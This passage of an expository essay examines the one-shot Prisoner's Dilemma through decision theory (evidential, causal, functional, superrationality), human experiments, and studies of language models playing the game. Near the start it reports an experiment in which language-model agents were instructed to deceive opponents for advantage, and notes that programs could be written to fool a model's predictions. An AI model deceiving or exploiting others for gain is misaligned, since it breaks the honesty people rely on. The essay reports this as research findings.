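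An agent that relied on such predictions would take a risk much like ε. If it mistook 12% of defectors for cooperators, its expected payoff against a defector would be 0.88 instead of 1. The risk could be higher in practice if an opponent wrote its program to fool a language model, since none of the 239 strategies were written for that purpose.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for ten-round games. After each game, the model could see the opponent's previous program and write a new one of its own. Some agents were instructed only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

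The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but didn't do much better than their opponents overall. In simulated populations where more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types.

These agents played ten rounds, so they could sustain cooperation by responding to earlier moves, without reading any code. Their programs increasingly did this, examining the opponent's code most in the first game and much less later, as the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether language models would write something like FairBot for a single round, where there are no earlier moves to respond to.

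## Does the dominance argument hold when the two choices are correlated?

Two agents can tend to make the same choice even if neither can read or influence the other. Suppose an engineer copies a program, puts the copies in separate rooms, and has them play the running game once against each other. If both get the same inputs and neither uses random numbers, they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each.

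A copy that knows this seems to have a good reason to cooperate. But defecting still earns 1 more if we hold the other player's choice fixed, as the argument for defecting requires. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about which argument is right.

### How much correlation is enough?

The players don't have to be exact copies for the question to arise. Suppose Row thinks that Column will make the same choice as Row with probability p, whichever choice Row makes. Row's expected payoff is then pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and (1 − p)T + pP from defecting. These are *conditional* expected payoffs, because each uses the probabilities that apply if Row makes that choice. Cooperating is at least as good when

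p ≥ (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

Let p be the probability that Column makes the same choice as Row. In the running game, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 4 − 3p, so cooperating is better when p is above two thirds. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. If p is 0.5, Row's choice gives no evidence about Column's, and defecting is better by 1, as usual.

The threshold varies with the payoffs. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post defending cooperation between players who reason alike, gives a threshold of 75% when the four outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and 3 years in prison.

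In the running game, Row does at least as well by cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that Column cooperates by at least one third. A high chance that Column will cooperate isn't enough. Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability 0.95 if Row cooperates and 0.7 if Row defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, but defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1. This argument therefore doesn't support cooperation by a player who simply believes that most people are cooperative.

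### Evidence and causes

Nobody disputes this arithmetic. The dispute is over whether a rational player should maximise conditional expected payoff.

According to *evidential decision theory*, Row should treat its own choice as evidence about Column's and choose the action with the higher expected payoff given that evidence. According to *causal decision theory*, Row should consider only what each action would cause. Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so Row should use the same probability q that Column cooperates when evaluating both actions. Defecting is then better by 1 for any q, as before, even if Row is certain that the two choices will match.

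Both sides accept that dominance reasoning is sometimes invalid. A student might reason, "I'll either pass the exam or fail it, and either way I'd rather not have spent the week studying." The student is wrong, because studying makes passing more likely. According to a passage quoted in *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Richard Jeffrey and later Judea Pearl showed that such reasoning is valid only if the action doesn't affect the probability of the event. When Scientific American (1974) discussed a related puzzle, many readers wrote that dominance arguments assume the states are probabilistically independent of the actions.

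The restriction doesn't settle whether the argument holds, because "affect" can mean two things. Row's choice changes the probability Row should assign to Column cooperating, so evidential decision theorists say the dominance argument fails. Causal decision theorists say it holds, because Row's choice doesn't cause Column to do anything.

In his lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Robert Nozick summarises his 1969 view and recalls an example that favours the causal side. Suppose the same genes predispose people to a disease and to a certain career. Choosing the career raises a person's estimate of their chance of getting the disease, but avoiding it wouldn't protect them. Nozick concluded that when the two principles conflict, conditional expected payoff shouldn't override dominance if the probabilities don't reflect any influence of the choice on the outcome.

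An evidential theorist can reply that people usually know which career they prefer. If the genes work through that preference, people have already learned the bad news from it, and acting on it adds no further evidence. But the theory still doesn't recommend defecting against an exact copy. The copy shares the whole deliberation, including any last-minute change of mind, so the final choice is still evidence of what the copy will do.

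Leslie (1991) defends the opposite intuition by imagining a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone, his double does too, so he can ensure that a bird dies in the other half by throwing a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as good as real causation for getting things done.

If two copies have both defected, the two sides disagree about whether one would have cooperated if the other had. A causal theorist says no, because the other copy's choice would have stayed the same, leaving the cooperator with 0. Leslie says yes, because an exact double couldn't have done anything else. No experiment can decide between these answers, since both predict that the copies always match.

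### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known version of this puzzle, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. If a very reliable predictor predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it has already put the million inside. Otherwise, it has left that box empty.

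People who take only the opaque box almost always get $1 million, while people who take both almost always get $1,000. But the predictor has already acted, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Prisoner's Dilemma is Newcomb's problem faced by two people at once. The payoffs in the running example fit his description exactly. Each player can take a payoff of 1 or leave it, and receives a further 3 if the other player leaves theirs.

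To turn the predictor into a fellow prisoner, Lewis removes the features of Newcomb's problem that don't matter:

1. The prediction needn't come before the choice. It only has to be something the choice can't affect.
2. Nobody needs to make a prediction at all. Any process whose result could support one will do, such as watching a replica of you in the same situation.
3. The replica needn't be perfect. With $1,000 and $1 million, the two theories disagree as soon as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.
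4. Your fellow prisoner is another person in the same situation, and so can serve as an imperfect replica.

Lewis's general threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. In the running game r is 1/3, so the threshold is again two thirds. Below the threshold, an agent following either theory should defect.

Lewis sided with causal decision theory. He thought it rational to defect however alike the two prisoners are, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays them. His argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem shows only that a person should give the same answer to both. It also undermines one excuse for ignoring Newcomb's problem, that reliable predictors belong to science fiction, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are, as Lewis writes, "deplorably common in real life".

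The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly. One possible reason to think so is that a player who is certain of facing an exact copy has ruled out two of the four outcomes in the table, the temptation and the sucker's payoff, and so may no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Philosophers remain divided over whether to take both boxes or only one. *Can you control the past* reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking both and 21% favoured taking one, while most of the rest said they were undecided or didn't know the issue well enough. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey, 39.0% favoured taking both and 31.2% favoured taking one.

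### If defecting is rational, why are cooperators richer?

Two copies that follow evidential decision theory get 3 each, while two that follow causal decision theory get 1 each, so it seems odd to call the causal pair more rational.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the usual causal reply that the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copies that cooperate do well because their partners cooperate too. A causal theorist judges a choice by comparing its payoff with what the same player could have got with the same partner. The cooperator who got 3 could have got 4 by defecting, and the defector who got 1 would have got 0 by cooperating.

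Critics answer that nobody who plays an exact copy ever gets that 4. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a choice between a red and a blue voucher. Dave pays you $10 for your voucher if yesterday's state of the universe would have caused you to choose blue, and $1 otherwise. He adds $5 if the voucher is red. You can't change yesterday, so under causal decision theory, you should take the red voucher for the extra $5. But in a deterministic universe, everyone who takes red leaves with $6 and everyone who takes blue leaves with $10.

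The causal theorist's reply is consistent, because having a disposition differs from acting on it. If a causal agent could fix its choice before the engineer copied it, its decision would cause the copy to act the same way, so it would commit to cooperating and gain 2. If it considers the choice only after being copied, it defects.

A designer who decides how an agent will reason is in the earlier position. If copies of the agent will play each other, the designer has a causal reason to make them cooperate with copies, since that choice determines what all of them do. The designer can accept causal theory and still build an agent that doesn't follow it in this situation.

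### Superrational players

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that cooperation follows from rationality itself. Two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, even though neither influences the other. In the same way, he says, if reason has an answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, every ideally rational player will find it. Such players know that they will all cooperate or all defect, and they prefer to all cooperate. He calls players who reason this way, and rely on each other to do so, *superrational*.

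Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to twenty friends. Each had to choose once, without consulting anyone, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector got $5 from a pairing with a cooperator, who got nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

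The result illustrates the strongest objection, that ordinary players are rarely near-copies of one another. Each cooperator made the same choice as 5 of the other 19 players, and each defector made the same choice as 13 of them. These two rates average 47%, about what coin tosses would give and below the threshold of 5/7, or about 71%, for Hofstadter's payoffs.

Even the friends who made the same choice often had different reasons. One cooperator flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The SEP similarly mentions that real twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, but don't seem to do so because of this argument.

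Twenty replies to Hofstadter's letter can't refute a claim about ideal reasoners. He later wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were highly rational. But his argument helps an actual player only if that player has good reason to think the other is an ideal reasoner.

Doubt can also spread between players who think alike. In a game by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit at a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Neither choice is dominated, so this is a kind of Stag Hunt. If the players decide independently, holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if each of the other nineteen has at least about an 89% chance of holding back. A player who wavers slightly has reason to think the others are wavering too, which makes pushing more attractive to everyone.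 Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever players are the most prone to it.

### Choosing for everyone who runs the same procedure

*Functional decision theory* tries to distinguish the kind of correlation that exists between copies from the kind in Nozick's disease example. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places, so an agent should choose as though it were deciding the procedure's output in all of them. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* states this principle for the wider family of *logical* decision theories.

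*Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the version of the game that the theory's proponents use. An agent and her twin know that they reason the same way, and they choose in separate rooms. The payoffs are the same as Lewis's: each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If one procedure produces both choices, the twins either both cooperate or both defect, so the theory recommends cooperating.

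Functional theory gives the same answer as Nozick in the disease example. The genes aren't an output of the person's decision procedure, so choosing a different career wouldn't change them, even though it would be evidence that the person doesn't have them. Fewer correlations therefore matter in functional theory than in evidential theory.

*Hofstadter's Superrationality* traces the central idea to Hofstadter, who said his letter demanded reasoning and left no real choice. Timeless decision theory, an earlier theory related to functional decision theory, also starts from the idea that people can reason about decision routines, including how similar others' routines are to their own.

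The main difficulty is that similar reasons need not lead to identical choices. Suppose one program cooperates with any partner whose code is at least 90% the same as its own, while another requires 95%. The programs are otherwise identical, and their code is 99% the same, so they cooperate with each other. But if each meets a partner whose code is 92% the same as its own, the first cooperates and the second defects. An agent that assumed the two programs always act alike would be wrong whenever the partner's similarity falls between the two thresholds.

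Defenders can answer that only the part of the reasoning that determines the choice has to match. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that giving your replica a different hair colour wouldn't make defecting rational. The agent still has to work out which differences matter. This is easy for exact copies given the same inputs, but for two people, or two programs by different designers, the theory needs an account of when two procedures count as the same.

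### Co-action equilibrium

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) turns the argument from symmetry into a solution concept. It assumes that equally rational players in a symmetric game will independently arrive at the same strategy. If that strategy is to cooperate with probability p, each player randomises separately, so their actions may still differ. In a *co-action equilibrium*, the players use the value of p that maximises each player's expected payoff when both use it.

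Each player then expects

p²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + (1 − p)²P.

In the running game this equals 1 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1, so both players always cooperate.

With S set to 0, Sasidevan and Sinha find that players always cooperate when T is at most 2R. When T is larger, they do better by randomising. For example, if T is 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the best shared probability of cooperating is 2/3. Each player then expects about 3.67, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, because each has a 2/9 chance of being the lone defector who gets 10. As T grows without limit, the probability of cooperating falls toward one half.

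Sasidevan and Sinha say that this distinguishes their proposal from Hofstadter's, in which players always choose the same action. However, Hofstadter had already considered shared probabilities. For his payoffs, he gives the expected payoff as 1 + 3p − p², the same formula, which is also highest at full cooperation. Sasidevan and Sinha's contribution is to apply the idea to symmetric games in general.

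The assumption behind both proposals conflicts with standard game theory. Sasidevan and Sinha report that the game theorist Ken Binmore objects to such arguments because they limit the players to outcomes where both do the same thing (the main diagonal of the table), which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can reach all four outcomes, because each randomises separately.

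That reply answers only part of the objection. The players' actions can differ, but each player still considers only pairs of strategies in which both cooperate with the same probability, and never asks what would happen if they alone changed their own probability.

Sasidevan and Sinha think it is inconsistent to ask whether a player would gain by changing strategy alone, because if both players are equally rational and know it, neither can suppose that the other would keep the same strategy. But a Nash equilibrium doesn't require anyone to believe that a rational player would deviate. Game theorists consider the deviation only to check whether the strategy is a best response. They can agree that two rational players will make the same choice and say that both will defect. Symmetry shows that the players' strategies will match, but not that if one player changed strategy, the other would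 too.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong?

An agent that cooperates because of correlation will still defect if it knows that the other player always defects or always cooperates, because its own choice then gives it no evidence about the other player's.

An agent that overestimates the correlation can be exploited. Suppose it thinks its partner will match its choice with probability 0.9, so it cooperates and expects 2.7. In fact, the partner cooperates only 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent's true expected payoff is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Defecting would have given it 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so it loses 1 by cooperating. It also gets 0.4 less than its maximin value of 1, which means its partner has exploited it.

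A smaller mistake can lower the agent's expected payoff without leading to exploitation. If the true matching probability is 0.6, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8. This is well above the agent's maximin value of 1 but below the 2.2 that evidential theory would assign to defecting. The expected payoff from cooperating falls below 1 only when the true probability is less than one third.

Impostors make the estimate harder. Suppose an agent meets players who look like copies of it, but only a share c are real copies and the rest are programs that always defect. Cooperating gives an expected payoff of 3c. Defecting gives 1, because both the copies and the impostors then defect. Evidential theory therefore recommends cooperating whenever more than one third are real copies. At 90%, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating, but it still gets 0 one time in ten. An impostor gets 4 when the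 agent cooperates, which gives others a reason to imitate the agent too. Once real copies fall below one third, an agent that keeps cooperating expects less than it could guarantee by defecting.

A comment on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the same problem with functional decision theory. If its followers cooperated with anyone who claimed to follow it, a defector could win their cooperation by lying. Both players therefore have to know that they decide for the same reasons. FairBot avoids this problem by proving that the other program will cooperate, but an agent that can't read its partner's program has to estimate whether its partner will cooperate.

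A safe agent can't rely on an estimate below 100%, and an epsilon-safe agent can cooperate only with a small probability, as in any single round. The exception is an agent that knows for certain that it is playing an exact copy. If it counts only the two outcomes that can occur, cooperating guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees 1, so cooperating is the safe choice. A causal theorist would object that the agent should still consider what it would get in the other two outcomes, such as the one where it cooperates and its copy defects, even though it knows that neither will happen.

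## How often do people and AI models choose the dominated action?

People often cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma played for money, even with strangers they won't meet again. In the single games described here, players who didn't know what the other would do cooperated between 13% and 60% of the time. Language models sometimes cooperate too, but their choices are harder to interpret.

In *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had 40 University of Iowa students play 20 games, each with a different partner. T was 1,000 points, R was 800, P was 350 and S was 0. Each point gave a player a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a dollar in that game's lottery.

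Changing partners isn't enough to make each game one-shot. If you defect against someone, they may defect against the next person they meet, who may later meet you. Cooper and colleagues prevented this by dividing the players into two groups and fixing the order of the pairings. By the time your partner met another member of your group, that member had already played everyone you had yet to meet.

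The students cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and 22% in the last ten. Based on the frequencies of the four outcomes, cooperating earned an average of 234 points in the last ten rounds and defecting earned 482. Cooperators averaged less than the 350 points they could have guaranteed by defecting.

In those ten rounds, 14 of the 40 players never cooperated, one always did, and the other 25 cooperated in some rounds. If everyone had cooperated at random 22% of the time, only about three players would have gone ten rounds without cooperating. So some people are consistently more cooperative than others.

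Cooper and colleagues classified the five players who cooperated more than half the time as altruists and 34 others as egoists, leaving one player who fitted neither group. They treated any choice that didn't fit a player's type as a mistake. The supposed egoists made 48 of the 89 cooperative choices, so they attributed more than half of the cooperation to mistakes. The close match between their model's predictions and the actual frequencies of the four outcomes is weak evidence for the model, because a model in which everyone cooperates 22% of the time makes practically the same predictions.

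### One choice each

Players can learn over twenty rounds, but in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people made only one choice each. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R varied between groups from $3 to $6. After choosing, each person guessed what percentage of the people in the room had cooperated, and earned $3 if the guess was close.

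The last two columns of the table show the expected payoff from each action at the group's actual cooperation rate.

| R | People | Cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 81 | 23% | 47% | 28% | $1.47 | $3.17 |
| $4 | 98 | 34% | 59% | 35% | $2.01 | $3.68 |
| $5 | 83 | 51% | 65% | 30% | $3.02 | $4.53 |
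| $6 | 86 | 60% | 68% | 43% | $4.02 | $5.02 |

In every group, defecting earned at least a dollar more than cooperating. But when R was $5 or $6, cooperators expected more than the $2 they could have guaranteed by defecting.

Cooperation rose by about 12 percentage points for each dollar added to R. If players cared only about their own money, nobody would have cooperated in any group, whatever the value of R. But almost every explanation of cooperation predicts a rise like this, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

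### Money and payoffs

Cooperating in these experiments was dominated if players cared only about their own winnings, but the theorem requires it to be dominated given everything they cared about. Cooper and colleagues paid players in lottery tickets to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, but this didn't control for how players felt about a partner's winnings.

Their model of altruism adds a fixed "warm glow" to the payoff from cooperating. With their payoffs, a player should always cooperate if the warm glow is worth more than 350 points and always defect if it is worth less than 200. Between those amounts, cooperating is better only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate. At the 22% cooperation rate of the last ten rounds, the warm glow would have to be worth more than about 317 points for cooperating to be better.

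Another possibility is the kindness described earlier, where a player values the other player's dollars at a fixed fraction of their own. With R at $6, cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other $5, whatever the other does, so anyone who values the other's dollars at more than one fifth of their own should cooperate. With R at $3, cooperating with a defector still costs $1 and gives $5, but cooperating with a cooperator costs $4 and gives only $2. With R at $3, such a player should therefore be *less* willing to cooperate the more they expect the other to cooperate.

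The participants did the opposite. Of the 24 who thought fewer than 10% of the others would cooperate, only one cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90% or more did. They may have wanted to return kindness, or assumed that others would act as they did. However, they guessed after choosing, so some may have guessed high or low to justify their choice. Charness and colleagues also asked 199 people who hadn't played to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess rose from 46% when R was $3 to 63% when it was $6, so people expect a higher R to bring more cooperation even when they have no choice of their own to justify.

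### Knowing what the other player chose

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared how people play when they know the other player's choice and when they don't. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a series of single games against different opponents. In some games, the experimenters told participants they had been picked at random for a "bonus group" and revealed the opponent's choice.

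Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019) report the results in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*. In a typical game, T was 85, R was 75, P was 30 and S was 25. Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

This is hard to reconcile with dominance reasoning. Someone who would defect against a known defector and against a known cooperator should also defect when they don't know which they face. Savage's *sure-thing principle* is the general rule that if you would make the same choice whichever of two things were true, you should also make it without knowing which is true.

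The difference between money and payoffs can't fully explain the result either. However participants value the four outcomes, they can prefer cooperating while uncertain only if they prefer it against at least one of the opponent's two choices. If people's choices in the known conditions reflect their preferences, at most 3% + 16% = 19% of them have such a preference. That leaves about half of the cooperation unexplained (18 of the 37 percentage points). One possible explanation is that uncertainty itself changes the payoffs. For example, someone might value taking a chance on a stranger's goodwill, which is possible only when the stranger's choice is unknown.

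Later results are less striking. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven sets of results from Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with the same three conditions. Cooperation was highest under uncertainty in four of them. On average across all seven, people cooperated 28% of the time when they didn't know the other player's choice, 23% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 18% when they knew the other player had defected. Cooperation under uncertainty never exceeded the sum of the other two rates, so differences in what people value could in principle explain all seven sets of results. But this would require a fair number of people who prefer to cooperate only with defectors.

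### Why do people cooperate?

Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know their opponent's choice often fail to work through each possibility. If they did, they would see that defecting is better in both cases. Telling them the opponent's choice leaves only one case to consider.

Nobandegani and colleagues explain more exactly how this could happen. They treat cooperating and defecting as two separate gambles. With the payoffs above, cooperating brings 75 or 25, and defecting brings 85 or 30. A player short of time or attention imagines one result from each gamble and compares them. Sometimes the player compares the 75 from mutual cooperation with the 30 from mutual defection, which makes cooperating look better by 45. The other three comparisons favour defecting, by 60, 10 and 5.

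In a simplified version of their model, the probability that a player thinks of a comparison is proportional to the difference between the two payoffs. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect then cooperates 37.5% of the time (45/120), almost exactly the rate in the experiment. The error is to compare payoffs from different columns of the table, since dominance depends only on comparisons within a column. Once the player knows the opponent's choice, only one column is left, so the error can't occur.

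The model implies that people who think harder should cooperate less. Nobandegani and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Kanazawa and Fontaine in which people with higher intelligence test scores did cooperate less. But Charness and colleagues found that, after they accounted for people's guesses about others, an extra 100 points on the SAT, an American college admissions test, was associated with a 2.7 percentage point higher chance of cooperating. Simple confusion is therefore unlikely to explain all of the cooperation.

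Players may also act as though their own choice influences the other's. *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2014) models players who each give some probability to the other matching their choice, and otherwise treat the two choices as independent. A player cooperates if that probability is high enough. Daley and Sadowski regard the belief as a mistake, though they note that a follower of evidential decision theory would behave the same way. The model also explains why people cooperate less when they know the other's choice, since they don't expect to influence a choice the other has already made.

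Shafir and Tversky's design can't separate this belief from a failure to think through the cases, because both stop mattering once the player knows the partner's choice. An experiment might separate them by letting a hidden coin toss, already made, determine the partner's action while the partner still receives the money. A player who compares payoffs from different columns would still cooperate fairly often, but one who expects similar people to choose alike would have no reason to cooperate.

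If people cooperated mainly to return kindness, they should cooperate most with someone they know has cooperated, but in this design only 16% cooperated in that case. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) also expected people to match their cooperation to what they thought others would do. They let one group choose a probability of cooperating so that its members could match their beliefs more finely, but that group cooperated less than people who had to choose one action outright.

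People may also cooperate out of habit, because most dealings in ordinary life are repeated and they bring the same norms to a single game. This would explain why cooperation rises with R. In a repeated version of the game used by Charness and colleagues, Grim can sustain cooperation only if the weight on the next round is at least 0.8 when R is $3, whereas a weight of 0.2 is enough when R is $6.

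Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence on habit. They also had 30 people play two ten-round games, each against one partner. Players cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round. In the tenth, when no punishment could follow, the rate fell to 14 choices out of 60, or 23%, close to the 22% in the single games. Most people therefore noticed when the future no longer mattered, so they weren't cooperating purely out of habit. Only three of the 30 pairs played entirely as the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts, although Andreoni and Miller had found support for that model in average behaviour.

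The fall from 38% to 22% in the single games is harder to interpret. Players may have been learning the game, losing a habit, or giving up on cooperation after meeting too many defectors. Charness and colleagues let each player choose only once, which removes the effects of experience within the experiment but not the habits players bring from outside.

### Language models

Researchers have a language model play the game by describing it in a prompt and treating the model's answer as its move. Two 2025 studies did this with repeated games, in which cooperating isn't necessarily a mistake even for a player who cares only about points.

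Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four fairly small open-weight models. The largest, Mixtral 8x7B, played 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random with a fixed probability. It defected more often against opponents that defected more often. But against opponents that never defected, it defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others, even though the prompt was the same each time and Chojnacki had set the randomness of the model's answers low.

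Chojnacki had the other three models choose a move for the fourth round of a game after each possible history of the first three. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there were 4³ = 64 histories. On average, Gemma-2B and Gemma2-2B cooperated with probability 45%, and LLaMA3-8B with probability 30%. These averages weight all histories equally, but the opponent cooperated in all three rounds in only eight of them. The averages therefore don't measure how often the models would cooperate with a friendly partner in real play. Chojnacki cites an earlier study in which LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected unless provoked.

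Chojnacki then used a *sparse autoencoder* to change the models' behaviour without changing the prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Strengthening a feature related to sacrifice in Gemma-2B gave an average defection probability of 22%, while pushing it the other way gave 69%. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so they alone can't have determined the model's choice.

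*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. The payoffs were Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The prompt identified the game as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, listed the rewards and gave the history of earlier rounds. The main text doesn't name the models.

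The best model from the tournament cooperated 81% of the time against opponents with a fixed strategy, compared with 79% for ten human players. Against opponents that changed strategy partway through, the model cooperated 67% of the time and the people 62%.

The reported payoffs are less credible. The model's reported average against fixed strategies is 4.25, but a player who cooperates 81% of the time gets at most 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, which averages less than 3.4. So 4.25 can't be an average payoff per round in the stated game, and it doesn't show whether cooperating increased the model's payoff.

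The results against hostile partners are also unclear. When an opponent switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The recovery counts against Singh and colleagues' interpretation that the model learned defection had become the best choice, because a model that had learned this would cooperate less over time. Cooperating more would also lower its score against an opponent that kept defecting. At these payoffs, a player who cooperated 67% of the time with a constant defector would average 0.33 per round, instead of the 1 it could guarantee by always defecting.

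### What a model's choice shows

Neither study tests a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once or a public goods game, and neither compares a model's choices with and without extended reasoning, so they don't show whether a model that works through the payoff table will act on the dominance argument. The results also apply only to the models tested, and newer models may play quite differently.

They offer little evidence about how copies play against each other, either. Singh and colleagues report games between language models together with games against the classical strategies. Chojnacki's results with Mixtral suggest that copies may act differently even when given the same prompt. If two copies each cooperate with probability 0.45 and choose independently, they make the same choice 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from two fair coin flips.

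Another difficulty is that models may already know the game. Their training text probably includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat, so a model that recognises the game may repeat the strategy that writers usually recommend without working out what the payoffs imply. Singh and colleagues made this more likely by naming the game in the prompt. Chojnacki called the actions "green" and "blue" instead of using the usual words, though a model might still recognise the payoffs.

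With the new labels, a model may still tend to answer with one word rather than the other. Chojnacki found that features tied to the words "green" and "blue" strongly affected the choice. Swapping the labels between games would show how much of a model's cooperation rate comes from the words. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent behaviour, which makes the results more stable but leaves out the variation between wordings.

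Finally, a model's payoffs are only numbers in a prompt, whereas people take home the money they win, even if they also care about other things. A model gains nothing from the points unless its training or instructions make it pursue them, so cooperating may be dominated in points but not by the standard the model is following. A researcher can reduce this doubt by telling the model to maximise only its own points. If it still cooperates in a single game, it has either misunderstood the game or failed to follow the instruction, and the researcher can't tell which from the move alone.
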